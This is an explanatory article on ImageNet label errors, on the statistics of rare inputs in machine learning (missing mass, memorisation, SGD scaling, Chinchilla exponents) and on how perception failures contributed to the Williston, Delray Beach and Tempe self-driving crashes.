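Some of the labels in ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, are wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and had people check them. They estimated that at least 6 percent of the labels in ImageNet's validation set, which serves as its test set, were wrong. In *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?*, Vasudevan and colleagues (2022) reviewed by hand all the remaining answers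 from a few leading models that were scored as mistakes. They judged that nearly half were not mistakes, though many of the others were plainly wrong.

A more thorough recount puts the share of wrong labels at about 12 percent. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 validation pictures using suggestions from models. In 3.8 percent of the pictures, they found no object from any of the 1,000 classes. (An earlier relabelling of 625 classes, in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), had put this share at about 5 percent.) A third of the pictures had more than one valid label. One of these shows a computer mouse, keyboard, desk and mobile phone, but its original label is just "computer mouse".

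Some wrong labels are obvious, such as "pier" for a suspension bridge. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) lists others, including a digital watch labelled "stopwatch" and a warplane labelled "projectile". Others take research to correct. One snake was labelled "Saharan horned viper", a species that non-experts can hardly tell from the American sidewinder. Volkov and colleagues traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder". Knowing where the photograph was taken let an annotator who could not tell the species apart by sight choose between them, much as data from a second sensor would.

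A model with a perfect score on the original labels would therefore have to get about 6,000 of the 50,000 pictures wrong. On the pictures that have a valid label, a model that never made a mistake could match at most about 91.4 percent of the original labels. EVA-02, the most accurate of the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested, matches 91.3 percent. On this benchmark, it is almost indistinguishable from a flawless model, although its results on the new labels show that it is far from flawless.

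| Classifier | Accuracy on original labels | Accuracy on new labels | Accuracy where both agree on a single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 80.9% |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7% | 89.0% | 94.2% |
| EffNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.9% |

(These figures count only a model's first answer. The fall in ImageNet errors from 26 percent to under 3 percent, quoted at the start, comes from a more lenient rule that accepts the right label anywhere among a model's five best guesses.)

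GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, gained five points from the relabelling, while EVA-02 gained almost nothing. Volkov and colleagues explain that models which rely less on labelled training pictures are more sensitive to the quality of the test labels. Their figures also imply that EVA-02 reproduces at least 1,370, or about a third, of the roughly 4,150 wrong labels on pictures that do have a valid label. It has apparently learned some of the annotators' habits along with the objects, and this raises its score on the original test.

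Bad labels explain only some of the errors. The last column covers 28,685 pictures with a single valid label on which the old and new annotators agree, and EVA-02 still gets nearly 900 of them wrong. Nobody has collected 50 votes for each of those errors, so it is unknown how many of the pictures are truly ambiguous.

The new labels are not definitive either. The seven annotators were not wildlife experts, the models' suggestions may have influenced them, and they were still rechecking their work when Volkov and colleagues published. The scoring is also lenient, because it accepts any valid label for a picture that has several. In an earlier study by the same group, the annotators rechecked difficult pictures for which their labels differed from those of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. About half the time, they either admitted they were wrong or added the model's answer to their own.

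Wrong labels become a bigger problem when researchers build a "hard" test set from pictures that existing models get wrong. Suppose 500 of 10,000 pictures have wrong labels and a model identifies 97 percent of all objects correctly. It makes 285 real mistakes on the 9,500 well-labelled pictures, but the scoring also counts 485 correct answers on the mislabelled ones as failures. More than 60 percent of the "hard" pictures would then have wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds this pattern in ImageNet-Hard, a test set of 10,980 pictures, and estimates that 36 percent of them have wrong labels, or 44 percent after correcting for wrong labels that its checks missed. An engineer who wants to remove a model's last few errors has to relabel the failures first, because training on a set like this would teach the model many of the annotators' mistakes.

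## Why are rare inputs so hard to learn?

Some of a recognition model's errors are unavoidable because the pictures are ambiguous. The rest come from imperfect training. Many of these involve things that a person would recognise at once but that appear once or never in the training set, such as an overturned truck or a horse-drawn cart. Some have ended in collisions. More data reduces these errors slowly. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, making them ten times rarer takes a hundred times as much data, and perhaps ten thousand times as much.

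### The long tail and the missing mass

Suppose an engineer sorts everything the car's camera meets into kinds and numbers them from the commonest to the rarest. A kind is narrower than a label, so "truck" includes box trucks, tankers and overturned trucks. In a power law, kind number i makes up a share

p_i = C × i^(−b)

of all inputs, where C makes the shares add up to one. A smaller b means a heavier tail, with more of the total in rare kinds. At b = 2, C is about 0.61, so the commonest kind makes up 61 percent of inputs and the next one 15 percent. The hundredth accounts for only one input in 16,000 and the thousandth for one in 1.6 million. Yet all the kinds after the hundredth together still make up 0.6 percent.

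Some real image collections have this shape. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives the example of SUN, a collection of labelled scenes in which a few object classes have most of the examples. Within a class, the ways a bus or a person can be partly hidden from view also form a long tail. The right b for driving is uncertain, so b = 2 is only an illustration.

The missing mass is the probability that the next input is of a kind that never appeared in the training data. After n randomly drawn training examples, kind i is still unseen with probability (1 − p_i)^n, so the expected missing mass is

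M_n = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n.

After n examples, a kind has probably appeared if n × p_i is above 1, and probably not if it is below 1. At b = 2, n × p_i equals 1 when i is about 0.78√n, so n examples include roughly the 0.78√n most common kinds. The remaining kinds have a total probability of about 0.78/√n. This is an estimate of the missing mass, and the exact sum is 0.69/√n when n is large. The missing mass is therefore 0.69 percent with 10,000 examples, 0.069 percent with a million, and 0.0069 percent with 100 million. Each tenfold reduction takes a hundred times the data. For other values of b, the missing mass shrinks as n^(−(b−1)/b), which is slower when the tail is heavier.

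The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass does not require knowing the p_i. It is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the data, divided by n. It works because an example's kind would be new to a model trained on the other n − 1 examples only if none of them is of that kind. The estimate is therefore the share of examples whose kind would be new to the model if each example were left out of training in turn. If 69 of 10,000 pictures are the only ones of their kind, the estimate is 0.69 percent.

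*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) shows that the estimate converges to the true value for heavy-tailed distributions, although no estimator does so for every distribution. According to *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018), hardly any method could converge faster on power-law tails. At b = 2, the relative error shrinks slowly, roughly as n^(−1/4).

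An engineer still has to decide what counts as a kind, and a finer division gives a larger missing mass. She also has to count encounters instead of video frames, because otherwise one cart filmed for 100 frames would count as 100 examples. The missing mass also differs from the error rate, because a model may correctly label a tanker "truck" the first time one appears and may mislabel a kind that has appeared before.

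### Why a learner has to fit single examples

Neural networks fit even the oddities in their training data. Feldman notes that they typically label 95 to 100 percent of their training examples correctly, even when their test accuracy is only 50 to 80 percent. Textbooks used to warn against this, since fitting one strange picture might make a model do worse on ordinary ones. But Feldman argues that on long-tailed data, a learner has to fit such oddities to reach the lowest possible error.

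Suppose a training set of 100,000 pictures contains one overturned truck. If overturned trucks make up about one input in 100,000, the model will be given more of them, and learning this picture will help. If they make up one in a billion, learning it will help very little. A single example isn't enough to determine which is true. Fitting a useless example does less harm than failing to fit a useful one, so the best policy is to fit both.

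Feldman turns this into a theorem. In the simplest version, every input of a kind has the same label, the learner doesn't know in advance which kinds are common, and

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples that the learner fails to fit).

The factor τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind, given that it has appeared exactly once in n examples:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)],

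where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind. For 50,000 examples from 50,000 kinds with b = 1, Feldman calculates that τ₁ is about 0.47/n and that about 17 percent of the examples are the only ones of their kind. A learner that fits none of them loses 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points. Lucky guesses among ten labels bring this down to the 7 points that Feldman gives.

Even the best learner has an error rate of about 15 percent in this example. The missing mass is about 17 percent by the Good-Turing argument, and the learner can only guess on kinds it has never seen.

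The argument also applies to mislabelled examples. If the only overturned truck in the training set is labelled "other", the learner has nothing to check the label against and does best to accept it, as long as that label is still the one most likely to be right. But the learner has reason to reject a wrong label on an ordinary truck, because thousands of similar pictures are labelled correctly.

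Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real pictures. They call a training picture memorised if networks trained with it usually label it correctly but networks trained without it usually don't. If 95 percent of networks trained with a picture label it correctly and 20 percent of those trained without it do, its memorisation score is the difference, 0.75. Measuring this directly would take millions of training runs, because each picture needs its own group of networks trained without it. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70 percent of ImageNet's training set. Each picture was therefore missing from the training data of about 600 networks, which they compared with the rest.

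About 32 percent of the training pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. As a group, the memorised pictures therefore helped accuracy more than randomly chosen ones, even though many were ambiguous or mislabelled.

The theory also predicts that one rare training picture will help a model classify similar pictures. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs in which a memorised training picture raised the chance of a correct answer on a test picture of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test pictures, or 2.9 percent of the test set. For 1,298 of those test pictures, only one training picture had this effect.

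Feldman and Zhang removed the CIFAR-100 training pictures that belonged to such pairs. Accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.5 percent, and nearly all of the loss came from the 888 paired test pictures, on which accuracy fell from 72 to 45 percent. A large drop on these pictures was expected, since the pairs had been chosen for their effect on them. The small change on the other test pictures is more informative, because it suggests that each rare example had helped with similar pictures and almost nothing else.

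Some of the pairs are artefacts of how people collected the data. The strongest effects nearly always came from near-copies or photographs taken together, although these were fewer than a fifth of the pairs. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) later tested the theory on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites the result as further support but questions how far the theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

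### Rare things made of common parts

Feldman's numbers depend on the kinds being so distinct that a learner does badly on each one until it has seen an example. But real objects often share parts, so a model that knows horses and carts may recognise a horse-drawn cart without having seen one. Suppose a road scene combines one of 50 objects, one of 20 kinds of weather and light, and one of 20 viewing angles. That makes 20,000 combinations of only 90 parts. A model that could recombine the parts perfectly would need examples of only those 90, and most of the missing mass would not cause errors.

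*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) applies this idea to memorised examples, suggesting that a model can combine what it has memorised from different rare cases. Memorising one rare picture would then help the model with more than just similar pictures. Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 experiment found little sign of such wider benefits, but it used small pictures and a network trained only on them.

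Recombining parts also fails when the combination changes the meaning. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an article by Koopman, a longtime researcher on self-driving car safety, gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the person is probably a pedestrian, and the car should stop, let them cross, and then drive on. If the person is holding the pole up, they are probably a construction worker, and the car should stay stopped until the sign is turned to "slow". Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but a model must also learn that it matters whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

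### The Mobileye derivation

Feldman's learner can get a kind of input right after one example. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, argue that the usual training method needs more examples, and that the number rises as the kind gets rarer. Both are executives of Mobileye, which sells an alternative to purely end-to-end driving, in which one network learns to turn camera images into driving by imitating people. Their article ends with a link to Mobileye's way around the problem. The company therefore has an interest in the conclusion, but the derivation is short enough to check.

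The training method is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, which adjusts the weights after each example or small batch. In the invented data, 90 percent of the examples are of one common kind, and a coin flip decides which of two labels each gets. These examples represent the many moments when a driver could reasonably do either of two things but the recording shows only one. The other 10 percent come from a long tail of rare kinds, each with one fixed label. Every input is a list of d numbers.

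A rare kind of input with probability p_i appears about p_i × T times in T training steps. Its label never changes, so each appearance shifts the relevant weights in the same direction, and these shifts add up to a signal of about p_i × T.

On most steps the network gets a common example instead. Suppose it already correctly gives the two valid labels a probability of 50 percent each. The example carries only one label, so the algorithm shifts the weights towards that label, and the next example may shift them back. These shifts average zero, but they do not cancel exactly, just as 100 coin tosses rarely give exactly 50 heads, and their sum grows as √T. Only about 1/√d of each shift lies in the direction that matters for the rare kind, so the accumulated noise in that direction is about √(T/d).

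The ratio of signal to noise is p_i × T / √(T/d), or p_i × √(T × d). Learning the kind reliably requires a ratio of at least about 1, which gives

T ≈ 1 / (d × p_i²).

With d = 1,000, a kind of example that makes up one in 10,000 takes about 100,000 steps to learn, during which it appears 10 times. A kind that is ten times rarer takes 10 million steps, because it appears less often and the network needs 100 appearances to learn it instead of 10.

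To convert this into an error rate, suppose the network has learned every kind up to number i. The unlearned kinds then have a total probability ε proportional to i^(1−b). At b = 2, ε is proportional to 1/i and p_i to 1/i², so p_i is proportional to ε². Substituting ε² for p_i makes T proportional to 1/(d × ε⁴), so the error shrinks as T^(−1/4). Making errors ten times rarer then takes 10,000 times the data. For any b, the error's exponent is half the missing mass's exponent.

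| b | Missing mass shrinks as | Data for a tenfold reduction | SGD error shrinks as | Data for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | n^(−0.67) | 32 times | T^(−0.33) | 1,000 times |
| 2 | n^(−0.5) | 100 times | T^(−0.25) | 10,000 times |
| 1.5 | n^(−0.33) | 1,000 times | T^(−0.17) | 1 million times |
| 1.25 | n^(−0.2) | 100,000 times | T^(−0.1) | 10 billion times |

The algebra is right, but it applies to a network with one hidden layer and artificial data. The labels of the rare kinds can be random, so nothing the network learns about one kind helps with another. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would do even worse, but offer no supporting experiment.

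The noise term is questionable even in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's own example. It applies only if the hidden units that handle rare kinds also respond to common examples. In their ideal network, those units output zero on common examples, and when a ReLU unit outputs zero on an example, that example doesn't change the unit's weights. A network close to this ideal would therefore avoid most of the noise, but the derivation doesn't show whether or how soon training produces one.

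The result also applies better to imitating drivers than to recognising objects. A clear picture of a truck has one right label, and once a model labels such pictures correctly and confidently, more of them hardly change its weights. Ambiguous and mislabelled pictures would still add noise, but they would make up much less than 90 percent of the data.

The rare kinds in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's data have fixed labels, so a program that stored one example of each kind it saw would have an error rate that shrinks with the missing mass, as n^(−1/2). Their result is therefore not an information-theoretic limit, meaning one that no learning method could beat, although they describe it as one. Only the slower decline of the unseen part comes from the data, and then only if rare kinds share nothing; the rest of the slowdown comes from SGD.

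### Checking the "Chinchilla" exponent

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the Chinchilla law for language models as evidence that real systems improve this slowly. They say that error falls as a power of the amount of training data, with an exponent below 0.1, and calculate that reducing error a hundredfold at an exponent of 0.1 would take 10^20 times as much data. However, the exponent in the published Chinchilla fit is much larger.

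The law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who worked at the AI company DeepMind. They fitted the results of more than 400 language models with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the average cross-entropy on test text, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. E is a floor that neither a larger model nor more data can lower, much like the Bayes error. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the fitted exponents as about 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. A refit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) assumed the two exponents were equal and put both at 0.353. With an exponent of 0.28, reducing the data term a hundredfold takes about 14 million times as much data. That is far more than most teams can get, but it is 13 orders of magnitude less than in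 the Mobileye calculation.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted an exponent of about 0.095 for data, but their formula had no floor, and leaving out the floor makes the exponent look smaller. With a floor of E = 1.69, Hoffmann and colleagues' value, and B = 410.7, going from 100 billion to a trillion tokens lowers the data term from 0.34 to 0.18, an exponent of 0.28. But if model size is no constraint, the total loss falls only from 2.03 to 1.87, which looks like an exponent of 0.04. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) makes the same point about computing power, for which the Chinchilla exponent of about 0.15 applies only to the loss above the floor.

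The corrected figure of 0.28 is close to the 0.25 that the Mobileye derivation gives at b = 2. The match is weak support for the derivation, because the missing mass alone would give the same exponent at b = 1.4, without any noise from SGD. Cross-entropy on text is also a poor stand-in for errors on rare road users.

The formula is also unreliable far beyond the data it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to small training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times the computing power. The predictions got worse as the difference in computing power grew. Extrapolating to 14 million times the data, let alone 10^20 times, is therefore guesswork.

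### The curse of rarity

Common examples can outweigh rare ones even without coin-flip labels. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) defines the curse as the events that matter being so rare that most of the data contains little information about them. The amount of data needed then grows dramatically as the events get rarer.

At each step, a training algorithm estimates from a set of examples which way to shift the weights. Liu and Feng divide the examples into normal events, whose contributions average zero, and critical events, such as crashes and near misses, which contain the useful information. Normal events therefore add noise to the estimate without changing its average. If a share ρ of the events is critical, and contributions from both groups are typically the same size, ignoring the normal events reduces the variance of the estimate to ρ times what it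 was. When one event in a million is critical, an algorithm that used every event would need a million times more examples to be as precise as one that ignored the normal events.

That factor is a best case. Liu and Feng say the equal-size assumption is most plausible at the start of training, when the weights are still random. Once a model handles normal driving well, the contributions from normal driving are much smaller, so filtering them out gains less. If the model can still learn from normal driving, those contributions do not average zero, and ignoring them would also bias the training.

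Picking out the critical events is hard too. Liu and Feng point out that the model has to learn from near misses as well as crashes. Even in a recording of a crash, the minutes before anything went wrong may contain nothing useful. They add that most research on unbalanced image data deals with around 100 common examples for each rare one, while in driving there may be a million.

### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

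Finding and fixing rare failures one at a time works only if there are not too many of them. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average. One car has 100 possible surprises, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The other has 100,000, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Both cars then drive a billion test miles, and engineers fix every problem they find.

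The car with 100 possible surprises meets each of them about ten times, and the chance of missing even one is below half a percent, so the engineers may be able to fix them all. The car with 100,000 also has about 1,000 unsafe surprises during the test, but nearly all of them are different, so the test reveals only about 1 percent of the total. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Halving the failure rate this way would take about 69 billion miles of driving, not counting the miles needed to prove that the car is safe.

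The two cars have the same failure rate when testing starts, so a company needs the Good-Turing estimate to tell which one it has built. After the car with 100,000 possible surprises has met 1,000, about 990 of them have occurred only once, so about 99 percent of its future surprises will be new. For the car with 100 possible surprises, the estimate is close to zero. A company that logged its failures by kind could track this share during testing. If it stayed high, further fixes would hardly help.

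Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on one of his slides, and measurements are needed to tell whether driving is more like one car or the other. His example is also more extreme than a power law, in which some kinds of unusual situation are common enough for early fixes to help a lot. In the related *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he limits the claim to simple processes of driving, failing and fixing, and says that generalising from observed data to whole classes of unusual situations will help.

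### Doing better than random sampling

All these calculations assume that training examples appear as often as they do in the real world, but engineers can deliberately collect more of the rare kinds. Suppose one frame in 100,000 shows a horse-drawn cart. Annotators who label a million random frames will find about 10 carts. If the cars run a filter that flags 1 percent of frames and catches 80 percent of the carts, annotators who label a million flagged frames, out of 100 million recorded, will find about 800. The labelling costs the same, and carts are 80 times more frequent in the training set. In the Mobileye formula, where the number of training steps T depends on 1/p_i², that would cut T 6,400-fold.

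A filter also reduces the missing mass. If it caught every unfamiliar kind, a million labels would cover all the kinds in 100 million frames, and at b = 2 the missing mass would be a tenth of what it is without the filter. The cars still have to encounter each kind at least once, so a larger labelling budget can't replace a large fleet.

The filter has to flag an input as unusual without being able to identify it. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) presents such a filter for driving. It defines a corner case as an input with almost zero probability under the training data, however ordinary it seems to a driver. One earlier scheme listed traffic jams as anomalies, although the Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler worked only in traffic jams.

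Schmidt and colleagues detect unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar conditions separately. For objects, the network keeps an evidence count for each of K labels at every pixel and computes its uncertainty as K divided by the total count. With five labels and a count of 1 each, the total is 5 and the uncertainty is 1. If the total rises to 100, the uncertainty falls to 0.05. For conditions such as fog, the method can measure how far the network's internal representation of the whole picture is from its representations of the training pictures. To test both at once, they added artificial fog to Lost and Found, a set of road pictures with unexpected obstacles. They report strong detection on standard benchmarks.

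Under one definition, a corner case stops being one once similar examples are in the training data. The model may still mislabel it, however, if there are too few of those examples.

Another option is to choose examples by how useful they seem in training, but the available scores conflict. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), which identifies important examples early in training, found no correlation between its scores and Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores on CIFAR-100. A team that kept only the highest-scoring examples could therefore discard some of the single examples it needs, according to Feldman's theory.

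Engineers can also change how much each example counts in training. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the car-parts maker Bosch note in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024) that standard training gives every example equal weight, however dangerous a mistake on it would be. Giving dangerous cases more weight, or repeating them more often, corrects this. Repetition can also strengthen a rare kind's signal against the noise from common ones. But repetition doesn't reduce the missing mass, because showing the model the same picture of a cart a hundred times adds no new kinds.

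Simulation lets developers generate rare events instead of waiting for them. If a failure occurs once in a million simulated trips, finding 100 failures by random sampling takes about 100 million trips. Importance sampling draws dangerous situations more often, then corrects the estimate to account for this. If it makes failures 10,000 times more frequent, about 10,000 trips are enough, and each failure counts for one ten-thousandth in the final estimate. In 2018, researchers including Duchi and Tedrake tested a complete driving system on a simulated highway using an adaptive version, which learns which situations are dangerous.

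Liu and Feng warn that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of things that vary in a scene, which is why most tests that used it in 2022 covered short scenes with few other vehicles. A simulator also produces only the situations that its builders or its data provide for. Koopman expects generated training data to help with some unusual combinations but doubts that it will be enough.

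New kinds of rare input also keep appearing. Abrecht and colleagues point out that when electric scooters arrived on city streets, many datasets had no examples of them, and a detector trained on those datasets would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian.

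## How have cars failed on unusual vehicles and road users?

Official records document why cars hit the side of a trailer, a woman pushing a bicycle, an articulated bus and a towed pickup. Wrong labels clearly contributed to only one of these collisions. In the others, the software either did not register the obstacle or misjudged where it would go.

### Detecting, classifying and predicting

Driving software usually first detects that something is in a particular place, then classifies it with a label such as "bicycle". It tracks the object by linking successive detections and predicts where it will be over the next few seconds. Planning software then sets the car's speed and path to stay clear of it.

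Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (45 mph) and its lidar detects something 7 metres to the left of its lane. Half a second later, the object is 6.3 metres from the lane and 90 metres ahead of the car. It is moving towards the lane at 1.4 metres per second, a walking pace, and will get there in 4.5 seconds, at the same time as the car. The software can work out that the car must brake without identifying the object, but it needs both positions to calculate the object's speed. If it has only the second position and treats the object as stationary, it won't predict a collision.

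Labeling an object helps a car predict its path when the object behaves as its kind usually does. For example, a bicycle in a traffic lane will probably continue along the lane. But assuming that it will makes the prediction worse if the label is wrong or the bicycle is crossing the road.

### Williston, 2016: the side of a trailer

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S was traveling at 74 mph (119 km/h) on a divided highway near Williston, Florida. Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, was controlling the steering and speed. A truck coming the other way turned left across the car's path, and the car hit the side of the trailer and went underneath. The impact tore off the roof and killed the driver.

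Two federal agencies investigated the crash. NHTSA, the regulator, looked for a defect in the car, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations, looked for the cause.

The car's automatic emergency braking activated only if its camera and radar both detected a target. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the camera system used a chip from Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's company, and identified targets using a large dataset of rear views of vehicles. Unusual shapes could delay or prevent recognition, and the side of a trailer was not a "true" target in that dataset. The radar was intended for vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla, but the truck was moving across the road.

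Engineers require two sensors to agree because braking hard for no reason at highway speed is dangerous too. If each sensor gives a false alarm in one moment out of 1,000 and their errors are independent, both give one together in one moment out of a million. But requiring agreement also makes the car miss more real obstacles. If the camera misses 2 percent of them and the radar misses 3 percent, the pair misses about 5 percent. If the camera nearly always misses a certain kind of obstacle, so does the pair, however good the radar is.

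The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) confirms that the car's data contained no sign of the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. Autopilot's cruise control could brake even for an object it could not classify, but only if both the camera and the radar detected it. The software therefore recorded no label or predicted path for the truck, and the car kept its speed until the impact.

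Tesla gave a different explanation. In a blog post that Heavy Duty Trucking quoted, the company wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side against "a brightly lit sky". If so, poor contrast was part of the problem, and the picture may have been hard to interpret, like the grey shape in the fog. The NTSB found that the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness told investigators that glare was not a problem, but a white trailer could still have been hard to see against a bright sky. Investigators could not check the contrast because the images they recovered from the car's camera came from an earlier, unrelated event.

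NHTSA did not identify a defect, though it added that closing the investigation was not a finding that none existed. It concluded that Tesla's braking system had worked as intended, because it was designed to prevent rear-end collisions and not to handle crossing traffic. NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers, and none had designed the emergency braking in its cars up to the 2016 model year to respond to crossing vehicles. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle crossing its path.

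This shows how much a system's reliability depends on the "given conditions" in the definition. On NHTSA's reading, the braking system did not fail, because nobody had required it to work in this situation. A system could have a perfect record within its design limits and still leave people unprotected on the roads where they use it.

The driver was responsible for watching the road. NHTSA calculated that the truck should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds. Braking fairly hard, at 7 metres per second squared, would have stopped the car from 74 mph in about 80 metres, a distance it covered in 2.4 seconds at that speed. So an attentive driver should have had time to act. Fortune (2016) reported early evidence that the driver in the crash may have been watching a film. The NTSB later found no evidence that any of his devices was in use, although damage made the results for his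 phone and one laptop inconclusive.

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, during which the car detected the car driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds and displayed seven visual warnings. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor, because the design let him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance.

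Tesla told drivers in its manual to use automatic steering only on highways with entry and exit ramps and no cross traffic. But the software did not enforce this restriction. It classed the road near Williston as a "preferred roadway" and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there. The NTSB argued that Level 2 systems should work only where their designers intended.

### Delray Beach, 2019: a similar crash in the dark

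Nearly three years later, a Tesla Model 3 drove under a trailer in Delray Beach, Florida. At 6:17 a.m. on March 1, 2019, a truck slowed at a stop sign but did not stop, and began to cross a highway at about 11 mph. The Tesla hit the trailer at 69 mph, killing the Tesla's driver, who had switched on automatic steering 9.9 seconds before the crash.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, Tesla told investigators that the car's vision system in this crash did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or threat, and that its detections never matched the radar's. Neither the collision warning nor the emergency braking activated, and Tesla said neither was designed for crossing traffic or for preventing crashes at high speeds.

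This crash happened before sunrise, so a bright sky cannot explain it. That doesn't disprove Tesla's account of the Williston crash, since the two cars were different models and darkness causes its own difficulties. But the similarity between the crashes suggests that the design of the sensing and braking mattered more than the light.

A truck crossing that road was not rare either. The NTSB reports that about 25,500 vehicles used the highway each day, including about 1,600 heavy trucks. Security guards at the farm the truck was leaving estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles went in or out daily. If Delray Beach had the same cause as Williston, the side of a trailer was missing from the training data because engineers had built the system for a different kind of collision. Trailers were common enough that the engineers could easily have collected examples.

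The driver was again responsible for watching the road. The car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, but at that speed it would have given its first warning only after about 25 seconds. The NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, which were Autopilot's design, Tesla's failure to limit the system to suitable roads, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that carmakers apply such limits.

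After Williston, the NTSB had asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to add such restrictions. Only Tesla did not formally respond. In correspondence about another crash, it argued that operational design domain limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. This argument is hard to reconcile with SAE International's scheme, in which Levels 1 to 4 all have an operational design domain. The argument also depends on the driver being attentive, and the NTSB notes that people are poor at monitoring automation.

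### Tempe, 2018: a woman pushing a bicycle

Unlike Autopilot, the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, was meant to do all the driving on routes the company had mapped in advance. It was a Volvo with a lidar, eight radars and ten cameras. On the night of March 18, 2018, it was travelling at about 45 mph when a woman walked her bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

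The sensors detected her early enough. Radar first registered her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. The system reported no faults during the trip. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists how the software interpreted those detections.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
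| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

(Elsewhere, the NTSB gives the first label as "other".)

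She was walking steadily across the road, but the software didn't predict that she would be fully in the car's path until the last 1.2 seconds, because its predictions relied on labels as well as past positions. It assigned a goal to most kinds of object, and normally predicted that anything labeled "vehicle" or "bicycle" in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It then adjusted the prediction using the tracking history, the list of places where it had already detected the object, but it stopped using that history whenever the label changed.

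After each change, the software in effect had only one position for the object, as with the second lidar reading in the example above, and usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. An object labeled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software used the goal assigned to that label and predicted that the object would travel along the left lane.

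Changing labels need not be so harmful, because a series of positions remains useful even if every label is wrong. But Uber's system discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her label, and those positions were the best evidence of where she was going.

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not allow for. People do this often enough that it hardly counts as a rare case. Between September 2016 and this crash, Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, mostly because other vehicles hit them. The test vehicle struck something in two of these cases, and one involved a much better example of a rare object, a bent bicycle-lane post that stuck out into its lane.

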